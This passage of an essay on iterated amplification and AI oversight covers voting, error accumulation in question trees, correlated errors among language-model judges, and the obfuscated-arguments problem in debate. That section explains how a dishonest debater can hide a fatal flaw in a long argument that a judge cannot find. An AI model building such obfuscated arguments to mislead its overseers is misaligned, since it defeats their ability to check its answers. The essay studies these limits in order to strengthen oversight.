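Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the study (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and are more likely to exceed 45% on the same tasks, so a team would probably add less.

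Amplification can respond to this problem by moving on to harder questions as its assistant improves. Christiano and colleagues increased the size of their toy problems whenever the assistant X got at least 85% of its practice answers right. Splitting then helps if X does badly on the new question but well on its parts, which may have been true of the finance tasks. The single agent also did badly at web browsing and command-line work, but centralized teams didn't help there, so a low score alone doesn't mean that splitting will help.

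One result bears on an overseer who is less capable than her copies. On the web-browsing tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator's team also beat an all-strong team, 42% to 32%. With the other two companies' models, it did worse than the all-strong team. This is mildly encouraging, but it is one set of tasks, and a weak model may not fail in the same ways as a person.

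Larger teams soon ran into limits. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and centralized teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less beyond five. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of about eight agents building software used the fewest tokens per agent, but token use doesn't measure how good the software was. A question tree could avoid some of these limits because each worker deals only with the one above it and the few below it, however large the tree becomes.

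### How small the gain can be

Christiano and colleagues argue that even an inefficient way of splitting a question will help, because a final copy of X that sees the subanswers will do better than one that doesn't. The planning results give reason to doubt this. Extra reports can distract a worker or use up its budget, which makes the combined answer worse than X's own.

An overseer can avoid most of this damage by first asking one copy the whole question and ignoring the team when it doesn't help, but she has to know when it doesn't. The average change of −0.3% suggests that she would gain nothing overall by splitting every question. She could gain a great deal by splitting only questions like the finance ones, but X would not get any better at the planning ones.

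Distillation also has to preserve enough of the gain. In the 2018 experiments, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it learned from. Suppose the team does 10% better than X, and the new X reaches 95% of the team's level. Each round then multiplies X's performance by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and ten rounds improve it by about 55%. If the new X reaches only 90% of the team's level, the product is 0.99, and X gets slightly worse every round even though the team outperforms it every time.

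## A million-step puzzle and how errors accumulate

Small losses can also build up inside a single question tree, because one wrong subanswer may spoil every answer that depends on it. A puzzle with a million dependent steps is an extreme test of this.

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to the third peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. When leading models tried to write out the whole solution in 2025, they did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

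*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using the small model gpt-4.1-mini for each move.

### One move per call

Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and this procedure:

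- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and that position goes into the next prompt. The prompts include no earlier history, so an error in the position at one step would carry into all the later steps.

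To prevent this, the system uses at least three calls for each step and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are signs of confusion. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens. In one very long reply, the model treated a disk as movable even though another disk was on top of it. It then listed three legal moves where there should have been one, suggested that "maybe the stacks are not as we think", and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

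Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini by estimating what the whole job would cost. It was the cheapest proprietary model overall and saved thousands of dollars, although one model cost less per token and another made fewer mistakes. The run still needed more than three million answers.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition and the rule for each step. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, describes it as the flawless execution of a known plan. The researchers chose the puzzle, which is easy to solve with a short program, to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, separately from whether they can think of a strategy.

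In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the model also had to find the decomposition. It proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, and voted again on how to combine the results, repeating this process down to a depth of five. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This procedure is much closer to a question tree, although people already know how to split a multiplication problem and check the result.

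### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For s steps, the chance that every vote goes the right way is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, that gives:

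| Lead required | 99.9% right per answer | 99% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 votes | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 3 votes | 0.999 | 0.339 | 0.000 |
| 4 votes | over 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.000 |
| 8 votes | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.976 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps.

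Splitting the work so finely also saves money. If one call makes many moves, two answers agree only when all the moves match. At 99% accuracy per move, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that giving each call 100 moves would cost about twice as much as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 would cost about 17,000 times as much.

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived an equivalent of the voting formula two centuries ago in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. If k witnesses, each truthful with probability p, all affirm a claim that was as likely as not beforehand, the claim is true with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If some witnesses deny it, only the difference in number between the two sides matters. Ten votes to seven is therefore as convincing as three to none, which is why the system can stop voting once an answer reaches a fixed lead.

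That holds only if p is the same in both cases, and a close vote suggests that it isn't. Step 10,241 of the puzzle needed 18 votes. The wrong replies came from misreading the notation and mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If answers at a step like that were right only 60% of the time, a lead of three would make the winner right with probability 0.77, not 0.999999999. The right answer did win, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples. But luck may have helped, because the wrong replies gave the same illegal move with different resulting positions, so the system counted them as two different answers and split their votes.

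Laplace also warned that agreement among witnesses is much weaker evidence if they could hear one another. Copies of a model can make the same mistake without communicating, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that the guarantee behind majority voting fails when errors are not independent.

### Chains of witnesses

Voting corrects errors at each step before the next step relies on the result. Without these corrections, even a fairly short chain of good witnesses is unreliable.

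Suppose one person sees whether something happened and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on. Each of them reports correctly with probability r and otherwise reports the opposite. If q is the chance that the current report is true, the next one is true with probability

rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

since a second mistake can cancel the first. Each link multiplies the distance between q and one half by 2r − 1. After d links, the last report is right with probability

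1/2 + (2r − 1)ᵈ/2

With r = 0.9, this is 0.90 after one link, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. The tenth report is hardly more reliable than a coin toss, even though each person in the chain is right nine times out of ten.

John Locke had made the same point without a formula in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In his view, a credible man's testimony about what he knows is good proof, a second man's report of that testimony is weaker, and hearsay of hearsay is weaker still. Laplace set up the calculation for a numbered ticket drawn from an urn, and a yes-or-no fact corresponds to an urn with two tickets.

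*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace's book for general readers, has a simpler version, in which a story passes through 20 witnesses in turn and each is right nine times out of ten. Laplace multiplies the probabilities and gets less than 1/8. He compares this decline to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass until it disappears. The yes-or-no formula gives 0.51 for the same chain. The results differ because Laplace's product is the chance that nobody made a mistake, while a yes-or-no report can still be right if two mistakes cancel. When there are many possible wrong answers, mistakes rarely cancel, so the product is the better estimate.

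The people in Hardwig's chains of trust face this problem too, even if they are all honest and competent. It also affects a question tree whenever a worker passes an answer upward without checking it. The formula covers only false reports, but a true report can still leave out what the person above needed to know.

### A tree of 364 questions

In a tree, errors can enter from several branches at once. Suppose every question splits into three, down to five levels below the top. The tree then contains

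1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

questions. If each worker does her own part correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all 364 are right is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 0.026.

Now let three workers attempt each question independently, and take the majority answer. A majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 364 answers are right rises to about 0.90, at three times the cost.

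Both figures assume that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake ruins the result. The second assumption is true of the Towers of Hanoi, but often not of other questions. If one of 20 estimates in a comparison of transit systems is slightly off, the better design will usually still win.

A tree can also be built so that it tolerates mistakes. Suppose the three subquestions under each question are three independent ways of settling the same yes-or-no matter, and the worker above goes with the majority. If each subanswer is wrong with probability e, and the worker reports the opposite of what she should with probability ε, her own answer is wrong with probability

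ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³)

With ε = 0.01, the error rate settles at about 1.03% no matter how deep the tree gets. The top answer is right about 99% of the time, even though somebody in the tree almost certainly made a mistake.

This fails when the workers' error rate ε is above one in six, because errors then enter faster than the majorities can remove them. When ε is one in five, the top answer of a five-level tree is right only 63% of the time, and each additional level brings that figure closer to 50%.

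*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the million-step result similarly. Its mathematics describes networks in which checking at every level keeps errors near a low floor, even at depths where a single agent would fail. It calls the match structural because the puzzle system repeats a random process, while the networks in its theory use strict logical checks.

### Accuracy at each depth

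In their 2018 experiments on permutations, Christiano and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with depth. Each level roughly doubles the power to which the assistant X must raise a permutation. The program H could work out squares and cubes by look-ups alone, so its accuracy on these soon approached 100%. At greater depths, H working with X was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because H needed several correct subanswers for each answer. X was in turn slightly less accurate than the combination of H and X that it was imitating.

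So accuracy falls twice at every level, once when H combines the subanswers and once when X learns from the result. Suppose learning adds an error of 0.1% each time, and an answer is wrong if either of its two subanswers is wrong. X's error rate is then 0.1% for squares and cubes, and each further level doubles it and adds another 0.1%, giving 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and then 3.1% for powers from 32 to 63. Over ten levels, the same arithmetic gives a bound of about 100%, and an error rate that high would make the answers worthless.

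This calculation is pessimistic because X might learn a general method that gives better answers than the ones it trained on. But X could also learn the mistakes in those answers, since its own earlier subanswers go into them.

How much such mistakes matter depends largely on whether they are random. If X gets 1% of 31st powers wrong in no particular pattern, the errors follow no rule that the next X could learn, and with enough examples it may ignore them. If X always makes the same mistake with a certain kind of permutation, the wrong answers follow a rule, and the next X can learn it as easily as it learns the right method. Asking X three times and taking a vote removes random errors, which training might have averaged out anyway, but leaves systematic errors in the training data because all three answers are wrong in the same way.

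The 2018 experiments had some protection against this. H's look-ups always returned the truth, and X kept practising small powers alongside large ones, so it could correct a mistake on a small power and the correction could spread to larger ones. In a comparison of transit systems, H could look up some facts, such as the length of a route, but not how much weight to give a quieter street against a shorter journey.

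### Checking answers instead of counting them

Voting selects the most popular answer without testing it against anything else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of five agents who all recommend a command-line option that doesn't exist. Asking nine agents instead of five may only make the wrong answer look more secure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites one exploratory study that reported a gap of up to 32.3 percentage points between choosing the most popular answer and always choosing a correct answer when one had been proposed. The study doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a panel can reject a correct answer that one of its members proposed.

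Running the command would expose the mistake at once. Such a check can be fallible, but it should fail for different reasons than the worker does. An overseer who suspects a population figure learns more from looking it up in the census than from asking a tenth copy trained on the same data.

Some answers are also much easier to verify than to find. Factoring a large number may be very hard, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and check the result. If an overseer can arrange a tree so that its important subanswers are easy to verify, she can check them instead of trusting the copies that produced them, and stop errors at the level where they arise.

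A check like this could have helped the million-step system at step 10,241. Both wrong answers put disk 13 on a peg that held smaller disks, an illegal move that a few lines of code could have caught. The program that screened replies checked that all 20 disks were present, but not that the move was legal. A legality check would still miss some mistakes, because moving the smallest disk in the wrong direction is legal.

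### Flaws that nobody can find

When an overseer can't check an answer directly, she can ask for the argument behind it and check that. But the argument may be far too long to read, and she would then have to examine a few steps and hope to catch any serious mistake.

Researchers ran into this difficulty while testing debate, a method related to amplification in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle what remains. Barnes and Christiano ran such debates with people as both debaters and judges. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

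Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that nobody is known to have factored. Quick tests show it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and concludes that it has none at all. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because that would require knowing roughly where a factor is. If the debate moves on to one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split it the same way.

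The honest debater also has a long argument, which proves that the test for primes is reliable. The dishonest debater says it must contain a mistake but can't say where. The honest argument looks much the same to the judge as the dishonest one, because almost all the steps in the dishonest one are correct too. She needs the debate because she can't check every step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

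Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that flaws are easier to find in a proof about primes than in a claim about factors. They worried more about physics questions, where they could build flawed arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater supports a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and might well be true, supports that claim with another of the same kind, and continues. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove whatever she likes.

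They believe the problem may limit amplification as well as debate. It can arise even when copies of an assistant are honest. If training rewards arguments in which the overseer finds no flaw, it rewards arguments with hard-to-find flaws as well as flawless ones.

One response is to change who has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

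Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If nobody knows anything about where the smaller factor is, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being empty and still be certain that they aren't all empty. To win, the prover has to name a range where 90% is clearly wrong, which she can't do without knowing something about where the factor is. Her trick relies on neither side being able to locate the flaw, but now the estimator wins in that case.

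Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computation. But the computation required rises exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small. They had to correct the main theorem of an earlier version because its definition of stability was wrong.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she can answer all the subquestions and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if one-sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, there would be no majority against the drug, so the conclusion is fairly stable. But if a conclusion needs all of q subclaims to be true, and each has a small chance ε of being false, the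 chance that the conclusion fails can be as high as qε. When error grows this way over many levels, the method loses its advantage over checking every step.

The solution to the Towers of Hanoi is delicate in this way, since it fails if any of its million moves is wrong. The protocol would tend to reject even a correct delicate argument, because it cannot be distinguished from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. Under the protocol, a city council could accept a transit design that does better on most of 20 separate considerations, but it might have to turn down a better design whose case depends on a long chain of exact forecasts.

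## Twenty-seven versions of one program and the mistakes they shared

Voting worked well in the million-step puzzle, but it is guaranteed to work only if the workers make mistakes independently. Software engineers had relied on the same assumption since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most give. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed.

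The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that separate programs would fail independently, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. They describe their test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### A million simulated radar readings

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted version.

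The programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence implies that the chance of no failures on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

and the chance of two or more is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the chance of exactly one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) works this out as 127 inputs in a million. In the experiment, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

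They found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. The specification didn't cause the shared faults. A shared teacher didn't either, since the common faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities.

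### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said a more disciplined process would have prevented the shared mistakes, and that a later study at UCLA had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study hadn't tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can do so even when their faults are different. They also thought the UCLA programs had little room to differ, because the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, whose researchers included one of the critics, did test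 whether its 20 programs failed independently, and it also rejected independence.

Critics also complained that the programmers were students doing a class project. Knight and Leveson pointed to the low failure rates, and to one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed together with one by a student who had none.

The critics also objected to counting a vote as a failure when most of the programs were wrong in different ways, since the system would then give no answer rather than a false one. Knight and Leveson replied that the system is supposed to keep working. The critics' objection is stronger in amplification, because an overseer who gets three different answers can investigate further.

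Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average vote among three programs failed on about 40. But a vote among independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed on only about one. The difference matters most where people need extreme reliability. American aviation rules allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level.

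### Condorcet's theorem and a shared blind spot

The hope that voting will make a group reliable goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

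where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is more than one half, P approaches 1 as n grows. If p is less than one half, P approaches 0.

Nine independent voters who are each wrong 20% of the time reach a wrong majority only 2.0% of the time. Now suppose that half of each voter's error comes from a blind spot they all share. On 10% of questions, everyone is wrong. On the other 90%, each voter is wrong independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual error rate at 20%. The majority is then wrong with probability

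0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.101

Adding voters can only shrink the second term, so the error never falls below 10%.

Not all correlation is this harmful. Suppose instead that half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, while on the other half each voter is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the others. Errors still occur together, because hard questions are hard for everybody. Here is how often the majority is wrong in each case:

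| Voters | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Hard and easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| 99 | under 0.01% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

With nine voters, the hard questions cause more errors than the blind spot. But each voter is still more likely to be right than wrong even on the hard questions, so a large enough vote gets nearly all of them right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if whatever the voters share never makes them more likely to be wrong than right, correlation slows convergence to the right answer but doesn't prevent it.

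So voting removes random slips, such as misreading a number, even when they are more common on some questions than on others, but it can't remove a bias that makes most voters give the same wrong answer.

A recent repeat of the 1986 experiment shows both effects. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed 200 tests. At least two of the programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

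The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average. Voting removed the failures unique to one program but left those that several shared. Most of the faulty programs confused the smallest circle that contains three points with the circle that passes through all three. The counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs making the same mistake, so a vote among all 48 would probably have removed it too, although a vote among copies of one of those 18 would not.

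### Why copies of one person are the extreme case

HCH, the ideal that iterated amplification would approach, consists entirely of copies of one person. Suppose that person is comparing transport plans for a city and believes that adding lanes to a busy road always relieves congestion, when in fact new lanes can attract more traffic.

1. Every copy starts with her memories and training, so every copy that works on the roads believes this too.
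2. If two copies get the same question in the same words, only slips can make their answers differ. A vote removes the slips and leaves the belief.
3. A copy that checks the forecast finds nothing wrong with it, because the forecast follows from something the checker also believes.
4. The copies that split the question don't ask how much new traffic the lanes would attract, since they see no reason to.
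5. The person at the top finds the result sensible. It is what she would have said herself.

A vote among a million copies would not correct this mistake, because they all share it. Any copy could find the error by looking up what happened in other cities, but it would first have to doubt the belief enough to look.

Human experts have this problem too, though to a lesser degree. People who trained in one tradition read the same textbooks, use the same methods and share teachers. The geophysicists who ruled out continental drift could make the same mistake without copying each other because they all relied on the same physics. Knight and Leveson's students lived about 3,000 miles apart and still made some of the same geometry errors.

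Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may also catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, careful checking makes a result more reliable, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors are ones that people share. Many members of a research team could then agree after checking their work thoroughly, yet have very little independent evidence that they are right about whatever the checks did not settle.

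### How often language models make the same mistake

In iterated amplification, a trained model answers the subquestions, so the model's mistakes matter as well as the person's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, tested with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, tested with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

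Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. When one model judged another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, partly because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An overseer who asks one copy of a model to grade another should expect this problem to be worse.

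Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They define the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. Zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy.

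They also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This is a worry for distillation because much of what X learns from comes from copies of X, which make X's mistakes. Anything new has to come from how the person combines the copies' answers or from information they looked up.

Statisticians often summarize shared errors as an effective number of independent voters:

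n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. However large n becomes, this number stays below 1/ρ. In the blind-spot example ρ is 0.44, so nine voters count as about two. The number describes how much information the votes contain and doesn't say how accurate the majority will be.

Kohli (2026) found almost exactly this with real models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models together were worth only 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

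The people who labelled Kohli's three sets of questions supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, more than any number of such models could. These figures may be too high, because the majority of the same people determined which answers counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports even less encouraging results. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

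The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes.

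Part of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If each judge appears to be wrong 8% of the time and the key is wrong on 3% of the pairs, the wrong labels alone could produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, which made far more mistakes of their own. The true correlation for the strongest models may therefore be lower than 0.56, though it would take a lot of wrong labels to explain the whole correlation.

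### Different instructions, information and methods

Defenders of amplification can reply that an overseer doesn't have to ask every copy the same question in the same way. The overseer can tell one copy to defend a plan, another to attack it and a third to estimate its cost from past projects.

The baseline for such remedies is to ask one model the same question several times. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, programs and the truth of statements. When they sampled one model repeatedly, the typical correlation between errors was close to 1, and a vote among three samples gained almost nothing. The typical correlation between models from different families was about 0.6.

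In Li and Hai's mathematical model, a vote among unlimited voters who are each right with probability p is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation of an underlying tendency to err. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves the majority wrong about 14% of the time. At 0.84, the average they measured for repeated samples of one model, the figure is 18%. Different models are clearly better than copies, but even an endless supply of them would remove less than a third of the error.

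Changing the instructions seems to help less than changing the model. Hossain and colleagues had five small models judge responses both by choosing between them directly and by scoring each one first. On their main test, two judges shared just as many errors when they used different procedures as when they used the same one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written programs in which combining models produced less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. In that study, the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or programming languages.

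These experiments changed how models approached a question but not the evidence they had. Varying the evidence should reduce some biases more. If one copy forecasts traffic from a map of the road and another from counts taken after similar roads opened elsewhere, the second might discover that new lanes attract traffic. The overseer doesn't need to suspect the mistake in advance if she routinely asks what happened in comparable cases. But every copy still interprets its evidence with the same beliefs, and a copy that is sure wider roads relieve congestion may blame the new traffic on a growing population.

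An overseer can also ask for different methods, as Kitcher's chemists could divide between X-rays and model-building. Each of those methods can succeed where the other fails, but today's AI methods may not differ as much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another type of judge, called a decision model, and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The study could not determine whether the overlap came from similar training, from overly literal reading, or from conventions that the human raters had never written down.

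Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but may also make the group less accurate. Hossain and colleagues compared these groups on the same 400 pairs:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
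| The six and the five together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed group has the highest number of effective votes, but the three strongest models are still right more often, though adding the small models to the six leading ones improved their vote by 1.5 percentage points. An overseer who can tell which model is best may often do better by relying on it than by taking a vote. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a vote among three models beat the best of the three in only about 10% of the possible groups.

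### Amplifying several people

Defenders can also propose copying several people instead of one. Christiano and colleagues describe a single H, but their method would also allow several people to each direct their own tree and then compare the results.

Suppose each tree is large enough to remove random slips, and each person has a blind spot that makes her tree wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If three people's blind spots are independent, the majority of their trees is wrong with probability

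3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With five people, this falls to 0.9%, a reduction that a million more copies of the first person could not achieve. If the three have similar training and half of each person's blind spot is common to them all, the figure is 5.8%. That is still a worthwhile improvement, but the smaller gain suggests choosing people from different fields before adding more from the same one.

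The 1986 experiment supports this. The errors in its 27 programs were far from independent, but voting among three of the programs still removed about 94% of the failures. In Li and Hai's tests, asking one language model three times hardly helped. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction.

In amplification, each person's tree has to get one vote, however many copies it uses. If one person's tree produces 50 answers and two others produce one each, mistakes from the first person's blind spot will outvote the other two answers every time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes a similar rule for image-reading models, in which each family of related models settles on one answer and then gets one vote. This helps when some families are much larger than others and the families are usually right.

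The three people may still use the same assistant for their subquestions, in which case its mistakes can enter all three trees. They would each decide how to weigh the evidence, but all of it would come from one source. Each person could use a different company's model, though the measurements above suggest that this would make the models' errors only partly independent. Training the three assistants on different data from the beginning might help more, but that is much harder to arrange than a vote.

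The overseer could investigate when the three answers differ instead of deciding by vote, which often discarded a right answer in the test on Colombian law. This could catch mistakes that at least one of her three people doesn't make. When all three trees agree, she has no such warning, and occasionally checking a unanimous answer against something outside the trees may be the only way to find the mistakes they share.

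## What reports lose on the way up, from Challenger to book summaries

An overseer can look into a problem only if she hears about it, and the news may have to pass through several people to reach her. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA not launch Challenger the next morning. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about this recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

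The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that seal the joints between the segments of a booster. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the ring moved into place too slowly, hot gas could escape. The next morning, hot gas escaped from a joint in the right-hand booster.

### The night before the launch

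Launch decisions at NASA went through four levels. At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified in writing that their parts were ready. Level III consisted of project managers at NASA's centers, including Lawrence Mulloy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, who was responsible for the boosters. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle program at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I.

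The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warning through these levels. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers told Mulloy and other Marshall officials that the worst leakage so far had come on the coldest launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers advised against launching below 53°F. But Boisjoly had no data showing how much the cold increased the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. One Marshall official said he was appalled, and Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning.

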